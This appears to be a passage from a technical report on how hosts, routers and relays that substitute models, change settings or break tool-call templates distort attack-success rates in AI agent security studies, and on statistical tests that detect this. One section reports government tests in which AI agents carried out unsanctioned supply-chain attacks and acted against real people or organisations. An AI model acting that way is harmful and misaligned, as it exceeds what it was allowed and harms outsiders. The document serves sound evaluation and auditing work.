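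Some benchmark tables already include the fallback in the model's label. *Behold Mythos!*, a DeepLearning.AI article, cites an entry by the testing company Artificial Analysis for Claude Fable 5 at maximum effort "with fallback to Claude Opus 4.8". The entry scored four points higher than Opus 4.8. An attack study could use the same kind of label and add the share of episodes in which the fallback answered. Inspect records whether the fallback answered in each episode.

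The same script can behave differently when another host serves the model. Inspect ignores its fallback setting, with a warning, when it reaches Claude through Amazon Bedrock, Google's Vertex or Azure. A tester who moves from Anthropic's API to one of these would start to see refusals on requests that Opus 4.8 had been answering as the fallback. Even within a single agent, model calls made from inside a tool do not inherit the main request's fallback, so a helper agent may stop while the main one continues.

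### One open-weight model on many hosts

A developer who publishes a model's weights gives up control over how other companies run them. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) examined 37 endpoints on OpenRouter that served one of two open-weight models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B-it. Eight used 4-bit weights, and ten did not state their numerical precision. Six appeared to ignore the temperature setting, and two documented adding their own system prompt.

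**Sampling.** When a study reaches a model through a router, the host decides whether to apply the temperature setting. Sakib and colleagues set the temperature to zero for all 13 of their models, but the models may not all have run at zero. Mei and colleagues checked whether the setting worked by sending 20 prompts at temperature 0 and at temperature 1 and comparing the first 16 tokens of the replies. A tester can do the same in a few minutes. If the setting has no effect, repeated runs will vary either more or less than the paper implies.

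Even the developer's own endpoint may have settings that the tester didn't choose. Mei and colleagues found that the developer of one model they tested applies a presence penalty of about 1.5, which makes the model less likely to reuse words that have already appeared. An agent often has to copy an account number or a file name exactly, so the penalty could plausibly make some attacks and some ordinary tasks fail.

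Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the open-weight Kimi models, traced many reports of poor benchmark scores to wrong sampling settings. Its *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* says that the company's API now enforces a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 0.95 in thinking mode. (This top-p setting limits the model to the most likely words whose probabilities add up to 0.95.) A team that ran Kimi at temperature zero on another host therefore can't reproduce the run on the official API. The API also checks that the harness returns the model's earlier reasoning with each new request. A host without that check might accept requests that omit the reasoning, leaving the agent with less of its own history.

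**Numerical precision.** Hosts store weights in fewer bits to save memory and money. The rounding slightly changes the probability of each word, and in a long episode one different word can lead to a different tool call. Moonshot AI uses long answers to competition mathematics questions to catch this damage, because short tests can miss it. Low precision is not always a fault, though. NVIDIA's *Kimi-K2-Thinking* describes the model as natively 4-bit, so a tester who excluded all 4-bit hosts would exclude hosts that use the developer's own format.

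**Reasoning effort.** More reasoning may make an attack less likely to succeed by helping the model notice that an instruction came from a stranger, or more likely to succeed by helping it carry out a complicated attack. Hosts and agent programs may apply a default level if the tester doesn't send one, so the tester should set it explicitly. The tester should also compare the number of output tokens per request across routes, since a host that ignores the setting will often produce much shorter or longer replies.

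**Default system prompts.** Consumer products usually add instructions that the API lacks. When Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 on claude.ai, the safety instructions in that site's system prompt improved the model's handling of harmful requests. A team that tests Claude through the API and applies its results to the app would miss that effect. On an open-weight host, an undeclared system prompt may appear as extra input tokens, as may have happened at the relays described earlier.

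### The template that turns text into tool calls

The chat template is the code that converts the list of messages and tools into the single text a model reads, inserting special markers to show where each message starts. A parser then turns the model's output into tool calls. A fault in either can disable an agent even when the model's weights are correct.

vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* gives a detailed case. A developer ran Kimi K2 on vLLM, a widely used open-source program for serving models, and replayed about 4,000 test requests that Moonshot AI supplies. The official API had returned 1,286 valid tool calls. The first vLLM run returned 218. The developer found three causes:

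1. vLLM dropped a setting that the template needed, so the prompt ended without the marker that opens the assistant's turn. The model often continued the conversation as plain text instead of calling a tool.
2. vLLM converted empty messages into a small data structure, and the template printed that structure into the prompt as if someone had written it.
3. The parser expected tool-call labels in one exact format. When an earlier message used another format, the model sometimes imitated it, and the parser threw away a usable call.

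Moonshot AI's API avoids the third problem by rewriting old labels before the model reads them. After repairs to the template, the vLLM run produced 1,007 valid calls according to the final results table (the accompanying text gives 971). Another 318 calls were still invalid, often because the model called a tool that appeared in the conversation history but not in the current request. The official API's Enforcer component prevents this by restricting the model's output to the tools in the request. The official reference for Kimi therefore includes software that does not come with the weights.

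These faults would lower an attack success rate. At the repaired run's 76% rate of valid calls, an attack that needs two calls could succeed in at most 58% of episodes if calls failed independently and the agent could not retry. In the first run, most attacks would have failed because of invalid calls, whether or not the agent resisted them. The completion rate for ordinary tasks would fall too, so a tester should report both rates and treat a simultaneous drop as a possible host fault.

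The template also determines where tool descriptions and tool outputs appear in the text. In the placement experiment by Sakib and colleagues described earlier, 35 of 78 pairs of models changed order in the robustness ranking when the hostile text moved. The experiment did not vary the template, but its result makes it unwise to assume that two templates would give the same attack success rate.

#### Checking a host's tool calls

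Moonshot AI released its test requests so that others could compare hosts. As EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier* describes, the check sends the official prompts to a host and compares the responses with the official API's, looking at whether the model called a tool and what the call contained. In Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier*, results from November 2025 for Kimi K2 Thinking show 1,958 tool calls on the official API and 1,703, or 13% fewer, at the hosting company Fireworks. Every call at both was valid, so checking validity alone would have missed the gap. Moonshot AI's own faster endpoint made 1,984 calls, which suggests that ordinary variation was much smaller than the gap.

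A later version of the verifier adds checks on sampling settings, images, long answers and coding. Running all the tests in sequence took about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each. For an attack study, the tool-call check is the most useful part, and a team working with another model can build a small version. The team would run the same set of ordinary requests with tools on the host and on either the developer's API or carefully configured local weights.

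### Holding a router to one host

A disclosed router may send successive requests to different hosts, so one episode can pass through several templates and precisions. On OpenRouter, the `provider` part of a request controls this. A tester can use four options:

- `order` lists the preferred hosts, and a list with one entry names a single host.
- `allow_fallbacks`, set to false, stops the router from trying any other host.
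- `require_parameters`, set to true, excludes hosts that do not claim to support every setting in the request.
- `quantizations` restricts the choice to given levels of precision.

Routers change these options, so the tester should check the names against the current documentation before a run. The last two options depend on what hosts declare, and a host can accept a temperature setting without applying it. With fallbacks off, an outage produces errors instead of answers from elsewhere, and the harness should mark those episodes as invalid. The tester should also save the host name the router reports with each response.

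Pinning a host does not protect a study from that host's own faults. In *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), Anthropic reported that from 5 August 2025 it sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers configured for a much longer context window. The error affected 0.8% of requests at first, but after a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic, it reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. Once a message went to the wrong server, later messages in the same conversation tended to go there too. Two other faults in the same weeks damaged the model's output. The model name did not reveal any of these problems, even to customers who requested the right model directly from Anthropic. A tester can guard against such faults by saving the time of every request and repeating part of the test on another day.

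### Testing the bare model or the product

Some evaluators remove the safeguards on purpose. On 28 September 2026, UK AISI reported that in simulations GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people install, more often than OpenAI's earlier models. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that the test used a pre-release version with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off, and that the attacks occurred in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

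Those figures describe how the model behaves when no classifier intervenes, so they don't show how often the released product would do the same for an ordinary customer. The same caution applies to an incident in July. UK AISI ran a hacking challenge 122 times across several models, and in 10 runs agents acted against real people or organisations. The models were Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* notes that neither was on sale in the tested configuration. The software developer Simon Willison found the outcome unsurprising, given that the agents had open internet access and no cyber classifiers.

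"Bare" needs a definition too. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes trained refusals, classifiers around the model, and later detection of misuse. Switching off the classifiers leaves the trained refusals in place. Anthropic also works with separate "helpful-only" versions of its models, which have no safeguards at all, but results from these versions do not describe the released weights.

A test of the bare model is better for comparing models or studying what training achieved. It keeps a change in a filter from looking like a change in the model, and it covers cases where an attacker gets past the filter. A company deciding whether to let an agent read its email needs a test of the product, with the same safeguards, system prompt and fallback its staff will have. For that company, the defence succeeds if a classifier stops the attack and the agent can still do its ordinary work.

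Few outsiders can run both tests. OpenAI grants its special cyber access to a particular organisation, project, model and product, and that approval can affect which model an alias reaches. Two laboratories may therefore request the same model name and get different behaviour. A paper that relies on such access should say so, because readers without it cannot repeat the experiment.

A team that can test only the product can still estimate a range for the bare model's attack success rate by turning fallback off and logging every refusal. In the invented test above, 48 attacks succeeded and classifiers stopped 100. The bare model's rate is then between 9.6% and 29.6%, using the earlier method for bounding the effect of an unknown substitute. This assumes that the other 400 episodes would have ended the same way on the bare model.

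## Checking an endpoint against the official API

When the developer keeps the weights secret, a tester can buy responses from the official API and compare an endpoint's answers with them. Checking an endpoint sold as GPT-6 Astra this way can cost under a dollar, far less than a full attack study, which may need thousands of agent episodes. The comparison therefore suits a team with one co-author in a supported region, a reviewer who doubts a paper's access route, or a laboratory that wants to check a disclosed router before relying on it.

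A check's false-alarm rate is how often it flags an endpoint that serves the advertised model, and its power is how often it flags one that substitutes another. Both depend on the models involved and on how much of the traffic reaches the substitute, so a published error rate applies only to conditions like those in which it was measured.

Asking an endpoint for its name is not a reliable check. *LLMmap* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) lists open models that answer this question incorrectly. For example, Microsoft's Phi-3-mini answered that it was GPT-4, and Alibaba's Qwen2-7B answered that it came from DeepMind. A relay can also write a name into the system prompt, which the model may then repeat.

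### Matching answers to stored profiles

LLMmap, the fingerprint test used in the shadow API audit, relies on questions that draw different answers from different models but similar answers from the same model under different prompts and sampling settings. Questions about the model itself often work well. For example, many models make up an answer to "When were you last updated?", but that answer still tends to be distinctive.

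*Beyond QA Matching* (2026), which reproduced the method, describes the steps:

1. Send eight fixed queries and keep the first 650 characters of each reply.
2. Use a text-embedding model to turn each query and each reply into a list of 1,024 numbers that represents its content.
3. Feed the eight query-reply pairs into a trained neural network, which condenses them into one list of 384 numbers, the fingerprint.
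4. Measure the distance from this fingerprint to the stored fingerprint of every known model, and report the nearest.

Eight replies of at most 256 tokens cost about 10 cents at GPT-6 Astra's list price of $50 per million output tokens, plus any charge for hidden reasoning. Pasquini and colleagues identified 42 model versions with over 95% accuracy.

Zhang and colleagues recommend using at least 24 queries and flagging an endpoint if the nearest model is not the one advertised, or if the endpoint's distance from the stored profile is more than 1.25 times the official API's distance. The second rule may flag the official API itself. Official GPT-5-mini had a mean distance of 14.57 (standard deviation 3.82), so the cut-off is 18.2. If single runs are normally distributed with that spread, about one official run in six would exceed it. A tester should therefore run the official API several times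 before setting a cut-off.

A flag from LLMmap is evidence that the endpoint answers more like another known model than like the advertised one. It is weaker evidence of which model was substituted, because LLMmap must name a model from its library even if the real substitute is not in it. Fine-tuned models are especially hard to trace. When *Beyond QA Matching* used LLMmap to match 22 modified models to their parents, LLMmap ranked the right parent first for only five.

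### Comparing two sets of completions

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) describes a way to check whether two endpoints produce the same distribution of text, using a standard statistical comparison of two samples. The test does not identify the model behind either endpoint. In its setup, each endpoint continues 25 short Wikipedia passages, drawn from five languages, ten times each at temperature 1 and up to 50 tokens. This gives 250 completions from the official API and 250 from the endpoint under test.

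A kernel, which is a function that scores the similarity of two texts, then compares pairs of completions to the same prompt. The kernel that worked best counts the positions at which the two texts have the same token:

$$k(y,y')=\sum_{i=1}^{L}\mathbf{1}\{y_i=y'_i\}.$$

If $P$ is the official distribution and $Q$ the endpoint's, the test statistic estimates the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD),

$$\mathrm{MMD}=\mathbb{E}_{P,P}[k]+\mathbb{E}_{Q,Q}[k]-2\,\mathbb{E}_{P,Q}[k].$$

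The first two terms are the average similarity within each set of completions, and the last is twice the average similarity between the sets. Suppose two official completions match at 12 positions on average, two endpoint completions also match at 12, and an official completion and an endpoint completion match at 9. The statistic is then 12 + 12 − 2 × 9 = 6, before any scaling. If both sets came from the same distribution, all three averages would be about equal and the statistic would be near zero.

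To judge whether a statistic of 6 is large, the tester pools the 500 completions, reassigns the labels "official" and "endpoint" at random, and recalculates the statistic. After 1,000 shuffles, the p-value is the share that gave a statistic at least as high as the original 6. If 12 shuffles did, p is about 0.012, and the test rejects the hypothesis that the two sources have the same output distribution at the usual 0.05 level.

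Gao and colleagues measured the test's power on open models they altered themselves. With ten completions per prompt, it detected compressed weights and watermarked output with a median power of 77.4%. It was much weaker at telling 16-bit weights from 32-bit ones. They also applied it to 31 commercial endpoints that served Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, using Meta's released weights as the reference. It flagged 11 of them, and each audit cost less than a dollar. Some flagged endpoints differed more from Meta's weights than a different model would have.

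Proprietary models are harder to test this way. Models from different developers divide text into tokens differently, so the tester has to compare characters instead, which lowers the test's statistical power. Even so, Gao and colleagues detected every swap among 13 models in every trial, except for swaps within the Llama family. When Llama 3.1 8B replaced the 70B version, the swap went undetected a quarter of the time.

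A flag from this test shows that the two distributions differ on the chosen prompts. The cause could be a different model, a hidden system prompt, another temperature or a cap on reply length. A pass applies only to the prompts used. In the shadow API audit, Gemini 2.5 Flash passed at all three relays on competition mathematics but not on harmful requests. Researchers testing attacks should therefore use prompts from the study itself, such as the first request of each episode.

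### Questions at the edge of a model's knowledge

*KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) introduces Knowledge Boundary as Fingerprint, which tests whether an endpoint gives the same answers to obscure factual questions as the official model, including the same wrong answers. One question is the boiling point of hexamethyldisilazane, which GPT-5.4 consistently gives as 126 °C.

Moderately obscure facts make the best test questions. On common facts, other models gave the reference model's answer 78% to 96% of the time, so those questions do little to distinguish models. On very obscure facts, the reference model repeated its own answer only 39% to 45% of the time. On moderately obscure facts, it repeated itself 84% to 93% of the time, and other models matched it 44% to 79% of the time. A wrong answer that the reference model gives consistently is as useful as a correct one, because the test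 measures agreement, not accuracy.

The method has three stages:

1. **Build the question set.** The official model proposes numerical facts in 15 subject areas. The tester asks it each question several times under varied settings and keeps those with a stable answer. The tester can also drop any question that a small, cheap model answers in the same way.
2. **Measure the official model's own inconsistency.** The tester asks the official API the whole set again, counts the answers that differ from the stored ones, and calculates a 99% upper bound on the mismatch rate, $p_0$.
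3. **Test the endpoint.** If $k$ of its $n$ readable answers differ from the stored ones, the p-value is the probability of at least that many mismatches at the rate $p_0$:

$$p=\sum_{x=k}^{n}\binom{n}{x}p_0^{\,x}(1-p_0)^{n-x}.$$

Suppose the official API's answers differ from its stored ones on 10 of 500 questions, or 2%. The upper bound $p_0$ is then about 4%. An endpoint with 25 mismatches would pass (p ≈ 0.15), while one with 30 would fail (p ≈ 0.02).

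Fang and colleagues put the cost of one test at $0.67 for GPT-6 Astra, their most expensive model. The set for Astra has 538 questions, sent ten per request. Building question sets for six leading models in May 2026 cost $7.07 in total, and a tester can reuse a set as long as the official model doesn't change. All 16 of their original models were stable for seven weeks. After about six months, ten of 11 were still stable, but the mismatch rate for the other, GLM-5, had risen from 4.2% to 16.5%. A tester with an old question set should therefore rerun it on the official API before concluding that another endpoint has substituted the model.

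In trials with 16 models, the method caught all 155 swaps to a model in the same or a cheaper price tier. It missed 13 of 85 swaps to a more expensive tier, and GPT-4.1-nano was the advertised model in ten of those. A stronger model can give many of the same correct answers as a weaker one, so fewer mismatches appear. This matters because some of the relays described earlier served a larger or newer model than the one they sold.

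A flag is evidence that the endpoint's factual recall differs from the official model's. The likely causes are different weights, a version change, or added retrieval. A pass is little evidence about the settings, because the method is designed to be unaffected by most of them. Fang and colleagues tested it on nine hosts serving compressed versions of two open models, and it flagged none.

### Why the published error rates disagree

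Zhang and colleagues built six endpoints whose models they controlled. Three served GPT-5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-Reasoner as advertised. The other three advertised the same models but served GLM-4-9B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-Chat. Fang and colleagues instead varied the role instructions, temperature and supporting documents for five models, which gave 30 trials with the advertised model and 60 with a substitute.

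| Check | Trial | Honest endpoints flagged | Substitutes missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMmap | Six controlled endpoints | 3% | 5% |
| Model Equality Testing | Six controlled endpoints | 4.67% | 18.67% |
| LLMmap | Changed prompts and settings | 19 of 30 | 14 of 60 |
| Model Equality Testing | Changed prompts and settings | 29 of 30 | 0 of 60 |
| Knowledge Boundary as Fingerprint | Changed prompts and settings | 0 of 30 | 0 of 60 |

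The six-endpoint trial is narrow because its percentages come from many decisions about only three pairs of models, and because each substitute answered every request. Model Equality Testing's 4.67% false-alarm rate is close to the 5% its significance level allows, so it is weak evidence of how the test performs when services differ for legitimate reasons.

The trial with changed settings has a different weakness, because the team that ran it had designed one of the methods it compared. Its count of false alarms also depends on what the check is for. An endpoint with the right weights and a different role prompt counted as honest in the trial, but someone testing attacks would want to know about that prompt, so many of the 29 "false" alarms would have been useful to them.

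LLMmap's high false-alarm rate is harder to excuse because the tool is meant to work under unknown prompts. It also flagged 5 of 16 honest endpoints when no prompt was added. Fang and colleagues had added profiles of newer models to a fingerprinting network that others had trained earlier, which may separate the newer models poorly.

A flag is much less reliable at a 31% false-alarm rate than at 3%. Suppose 10 of 100 endpoints substitute models and LLMmap catches 95% of them. At a 3% false-alarm rate, it would flag nine or ten substituting endpoints and about three honest ones, so 78% of its flags would be right. At 31%, it would flag about 28 honest endpoints, and about a quarter of its flags would be right. A tester can estimate the false-alarm rate for a given model by comparing the official API with itself several times.

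Knowledge Boundary as Fingerprint raised no false alarms in the 16 original honest trials or in 28 later ones with newly built question sets. Zero false alarms in 44 trials is still compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 7%.

### One accuracy comparison, step by step

The relay audit by Wu and colleagues used a simpler statistic, the share of correct answers. They asked 25 questions five times each, which gave 125 answers from each endpoint. At one cheap relay, the endpoint sold as Claude Opus 5 answered 70.4% correctly, compared with 99.2% for the official API.

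| | Correct | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relay | 88 | 37 | 125 |
| Official API | 124 | 1 | 125 |

Given 38 wrong answers in total, Fisher's exact test gives a probability of about $1.4\times10^{-11}$ for a split at least as uneven as 37 to 1 if both sides were equally accurate. Because the team tested 13 relay-model pairs in that batch, they applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which raises p-values to allow for the number of tests. It can multiply a value by at most 13 here, so the corrected value, $q$, is at most about $1.8\times10^{-10}$.

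Their labels combine $q$ with the size of the gap:

- "Confirmed" requires $q$ below 0.05 and a gap of more than 20 points.
- "Suspected" covers smaller gaps with $q$ below 0.05, and gaps of at least 20 points with $q$ between 0.05 and 0.15.
- "No evidence" covers everything else.

The relay's 28.8-point gap qualifies as a "confirmed behavioral inconsistency". Wu and colleagues stress that this label does not confirm a substituted model.

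The calculation treats the 125 answers as independent, but each of the 25 questions was asked five times, and a model that gets a question wrong once will probably get it wrong again. In the extreme case, all five answers to a question would always agree. The data would then amount to about 18 of 25 questions correct against 25 of 25, and Fisher's test would give p ≈ 0.01. Multiplying by 13 could raise this to 0.125, and the label would drop to "suspected".

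Wu and colleagues checked for this problem by resampling whole questions, with all their answers, 20,000 times. The 95% interval for the gap ran from 12.8 to 46.4 points, about twice as wide as 125 independent answers would give. The relay's endpoint clearly did worse on these questions, but the size of the gap is uncertain and could differ on another set of questions. Asking more questions with fewer repeats would have given a more precise result for the same budget.

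The main analysis counts a refusal as a wrong answer. At the relay where Claude Opus 5 often refused harmless requests, this produced a gap of 20.8 points and the label "confirmed". Without the refusals, the label was "no evidence". At another relay, a gap of 8.8 points was flagged only when refusals counted as wrong, and the flag disappeared when the team changed two of the 25 questions.

Whether to count refusals depends on the purpose of the test. Excluding them gives a better indication of whether the same model answered. But extra refusals can stop attacks, so an attack tester should report the refusal rate for each route as a separate result.

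### When the substitute answers only some requests

A relay that sends every request to a cheaper model is fairly easy to catch. To measure detection at lower substitution rates, Wu and colleagues mixed official answers with answers from cheaper models and ran the accuracy comparison on 1,000 simulated endpoints for each mixture. The table shows the share of endpoints that the comparison flagged.

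| Advertised model | Substitute | 10% replaced | 25% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 94.1% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5 | GPT-6 Luna | 2.1% | 54.2% | 99.5% | 100% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 47.1% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Luna | 0% | 4.0% | 77.7% | 100% |

Luna is hard to detect in place of Astra because it does well on the same questions. Its training data run later than Astra's, so questions about recent events do not distinguish the two models. Even when Luna answered every question, the gap in scores usually stayed below 20 points. If Luna answered only 25% of the questions, the gap would usually be under 5 points, not much more than the official API's own variation between collections. Detecting a drop from 99% to 95% with 80% power would take roughly 300 independent questions on each side, compared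 with the 25 used here.

These detection rates are probably higher than they would be in real use. The team chose questions that the cheaper models had failed, then drew the simulated substitute answers from those same failures. A model counted as failing a question if at least two of its three answers were wrong. A substitute that answers a question correctly half the time would sometimes fail by chance, and its recorded accuracy would then average 25%, which the simulation used instead of the real 50%. The simulation also had at most three substitute answers per question to draw from, and each run used a single test without the correction for multiple tests that the real audit applied.

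Fang and colleagues ran similar simulations for their method, asking the whole question set twice. The method reached 95% power once a budget model answered 15% to 34% of requests, depending on the pair of models. For substitutes closer in quality to the advertised model, the threshold was 22% to 55%. Each request contains ten questions, so diverting one request changes ten answers together, which leaves fewer independent observations than questions.

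These thresholds are high for an attack study. In the earlier worked examples, substituting a very different model in about 10% of episodes was enough to move an attack success rate by its full margin of error. An endpoint could therefore pass these checks and still distort the published figure.

#### Turning mismatches into a substitution rate

The knowledge questions can also give an estimate of ρ for the mixture formula. If the official model disagrees with its stored answers at rate $a$, the substitute at rate $s$ and the endpoint at rate $d$, then

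$$\hat\rho=\frac{d-a}{s-a}.$$

If the mismatch rate is 2% for the official model, 50% for the substitute and 8% for the endpoint, the estimated share of requests sent to the substitute is (8 − 2)/(50 − 2), or 12.5%. If the substitute is unknown, the tester can repeat the calculation for several candidates. Candidates with mismatch rates from 30% to 60% would give estimates from about 21% down to 10%. This range does not account for sampling error, and it holds only if the true substitute is among the candidates and the relay routes test questions in the same way as other requests.

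### Fitting the checks to an attack study

The best check depends on which fault would do the most damage. For a ranking of models by robustness, the main worry is the wrong weights, and the knowledge questions have the best record of detecting them. Hidden instructions are a greater risk to a study of defences written into the system prompt, and Model Equality Testing is more likely to detect those. Neither check replaces a test of behaviour. The shadow API audit found endpoints that had the right fingerprint but only half the official API's accuracy, and Zhang and colleagues say that passing both LLMmap and Model Equality Testing means only that the tests found no evidence of substitution, not that the model is genuine.

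They recommend running both tests and avoiding the endpoint if either flags it. This raises the false-alarm rate to about 7.5% and cuts the share of missed substitutes to about 1%, given the error rates from their six endpoints and assuming the two tests err independently. The 1% estimate is too low, because a substitute that closely resembles the advertised model is likely to pass both tests.

Test questions should be sent in the same form as the study's own requests, since a relay may route short questions and long agent conversations differently. Fang and colleagues showed that this is possible by sending their questions through three coding agents with their full system prompts in place. All four agent-model combinations they tried matched the official API closely enough to pass. An attack tester could likewise send the questions through the harness, with the tool descriptions attached,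 and collect the official reference in the same way.

Passing a check at the start of a study does not show that an endpoint will keep serving the same model in later weeks. Zhang and colleagues suggest mixing a few test queries into the traffic every day or every few thousand requests. Even repeated passes cannot rule out substitution, because a service may recognise test traffic and treat it differently from ordinary requests.

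The most direct check is to run some of the attack cases through the official API as well. In the earlier example, substitution raised GLM-5.1's attack success rate from 35% to 50%. Detecting that difference with 80% power would take about 170 cases through each route. This comparison measures the same attack success rate that the study will publish, and it can detect changes caused by hidden prompts, shortened reasoning or broken tool calls as well as by a different model. It doesn't identify which of them caused a gap.

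## Checking an open-weight endpoint against its weights, and proof from the server

When a model's weights are public, a tester can use them as the reference instead of the developer's API. The tester downloads the weights, feeds them text the endpoint returned, and calculates how likely the named model was to produce it. This takes only one reply per prompt. It also works with ordinary prompts, so the host has no special test questions to recognise.

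Honest hosts run the same weights with different temperatures, word penalties and system prompts, all of which change how likely the replies are. Flagging every endpoint whose replies are less likely than those from the tester's own copy of the model therefore raises false alarms. *API-TAIL*, the study whose survey of OpenRouter hosts was discussed earlier, found that its test flagged the model developer's own endpoint in 27% of audits with short replies when the list of legitimate settings omitted word penalties.

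### One temperature for the whole batch

API-TAIL distinguishes a legitimate setting from a substituted model by how each affects a batch of replies. A setting such as a higher temperature shifts all the replies, while a substitute that answers only some requests produces individual replies that the named model was unlikely to produce at any temperature.

The method measures each token's surprisal, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the named model gave it. Some surprise is normal, because a model that samples at random will sometimes pick unlikely words. The score therefore compares the surprisal $s_t$ of each token with the average surprisal $H_t$ that the model's own samples would have at that point, and divides the total by its standard deviation:

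$$z(T)=\frac{\sum_{t}\bigl(s_t(T)-H_t(T)\bigr)}{\sqrt{\sum_{t}\sigma_t^2(T)}},$$

where $\sigma_t^2$ is the variance of the surprisal at token $t$ and $T$ is the temperature.

As a simplified example, suppose that at each of 30 positions the model gives one word a 90% probability and another word 10%. A typical reply contains three of the less likely words and has a z-score of 0. A reply with eight of them has a z-score of 3.0. But if the host used a temperature of 1.5, the less likely word would have a probability of about 19%, and the same reply would have a z-score of 1.1.

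An audit has five steps:

1. Send 200 different prompts to the endpoint and save one reply to each.
2. Run every reply through the weights on a local machine, and calculate z at each temperature from 0.30 to 1.80 in steps of 0.01.
3. Choose the single temperature at which the 200 scores add up to as near zero as possible.
4. Count the replies that still score above 3 at that temperature.
5. Flag the endpoint if the count exceeds a threshold.

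If the scores followed a normal distribution, fewer than one honest reply in 200 would score above 3. The thresholds are higher, from 5 to 8, because changing the temperature can't fully reproduce the effect of a word penalty or a hidden system prompt. To set them, Mei and colleagues generated replies locally under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations, simulated 2,000 honest audits for each, and found the count that 95% of the audits did not exceed. The threshold is the largest of these counts, so the false-alarm rate should be at most about 5% under every configuration on the list.

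Fitting the temperature keeps the threshold low enough to be useful. With the temperature fixed at 1, the threshold had to allow for every legitimate temperature, and the test detected nothing in three of the four experiments. The fitting method also matters. Maximum likelihood, the usual statistical method, gives more weight to replies whose surprisal varies more. It found almost the same temperatures, but in one experiment it raised the threshold from 5 to 10 and cut detection from 69% to about 6%.

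### How often the test catches a substitute

The October 2026 evaluation covered 26 ordinary endpoints on OpenRouter, 17 for Qwen3.8-27B and nine for Gemma-4-31B-it. The team used short replies of up to 30 tokens at a fixed temperature and longer replies of up to 400 tokens at each host's default settings. The table shows the highest false-alarm rate at any of these endpoints and the share of simulated audits that detected the main substitute. Each audit used 200 requests.

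| Model sold | Substitute | Replies | Highest false-alarm rate | 5% replaced | 10% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B | Short | 3.5% | 9% | 33% | 73% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B | Long | 0.2% | 19% | 69% | 98% |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | Gemma-4-26B-A4B | Short | 0.3% | 29% | 89% | 100% |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | Gemma-4-26B-A4B | Long | 6.9% | 95% | 100% | 100% |

The threshold explains the low figures in the top row. At a 10% substitution rate, the substitute writes about 20 of the 200 replies, and at least eight replies must score above 3 to raise a flag. Qwen3.6-27B is the previous release of the same model, and Qwen3.8-27B could easily have written many of the older model's short replies. Doubling the audit to 400 requests raised detection in that row from 33% to 62%. Models from another family were much easier to catch. The audit caught DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash almost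 every time when it replaced either model in 10% of requests.

When the substitute was Qwen3.6-27B, served from the developer's own platform and writing long replies, the test detected it in no more than 7% of audits at any audit size or substitution rate in the study. When another company served its own copy of the same release, the test detected it in 69% of audits at a 10% substitution rate. Whether the test detects a substitute can therefore depend on how the host runs it. An older release is a plausible substitute because a host may not have updated its copy.

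These figures come from a preprint by a company, TokenRhythm Technologies, and depend on two assumptions. Mei and colleagues classed 26 endpoints as honest based on the hosts' documentation and a short check of the temperature setting, so they could not be certain that all of them served the right weights. They also built the substitution cases themselves, by mixing real replies from substitutes with locally generated replies from the named model, so none was a confirmed substitution by a real host.

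#### What a flag or a pass means for an attack study

The test can flag a host for reasons other than a substituted model. One host openly adds its own system prompt, and the test flagged it in 79% of audits with short replies and 99% of audits with long ones. The test almost never flagged hosts with 4-bit weights on short replies, and it flagged them only some of the time on long ones.

An endpoint can pass the test even when substitution causes a large error in the measured attack success rate. The test often misses substitution of 5% of requests, which can affect up to half the episodes when each episode has ten requests. The test's evaluation used chat, code and mathematics prompts, so a tester would need to recalibrate the threshold on agent requests that include the tool descriptions.

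After that recalibration, the tester could score the replies already saved in the study's logs, provided the logs contain everything the model wrote. If they leave out hidden reasoning, the replies can't be scored this way, because the probability of an answer depends on the reasoning before it. Scoring gives exactly the same result every time on the same set-up, so a reviewer with the weights could repeat the check.

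### Ranks and log-probabilities

*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) compares each of the endpoint's replies with replies the tester generates locally from the same prompt. The test scores every reply by how highly the named model ranked each token, then finds where the endpoint's reply falls in the order. If the endpoint serves the same model with the same settings, its reply is equally likely to land anywhere, so the positions should spread evenly over many prompts. A cluster near one end is evidence that the model or settings differ.

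Zhu and colleagues report that the test detects compressed weights, harmful fine-tuning and full substitution with fewer queries than earlier methods. The test needs much more local computation than API-TAIL. In the version that Mei and colleagues ran for comparison, the tester generates 100 local replies per prompt, or 20,000 for an audit of 200 prompts.

In that comparison, the rank test also had zero power to detect 10% substitution by the main substitutes. This is limited evidence against the test, because Mei and colleagues adapted it themselves and set its threshold to tolerate all their legitimate configurations. A tester who has fixed every setting and wants to detect any deviation could use a stricter threshold. A host that knows the method might also evade it, and Zhu and colleagues did not test one that diverts only the prompts on which its substitute would look unusual.

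*Ventor-QTest* (2026) tests an endpoint without needing long replies. The tester gets the probabilities of the possible answers from a trusted copy of the model, then sends the same prompt to the endpoint many times and counts the replies. If the trusted copy gives "yes" 60%, "no" 30% and everything else 10%, an endpoint serving the same model should return about 30 "yes", 15 "no" and 5 other replies in 50 requests. The tester fixes the prompts, answer categories and number of repeats before collecting any data. Unreadable replies count as "everything else", so a host can't keep replies out of the count by garbling them.

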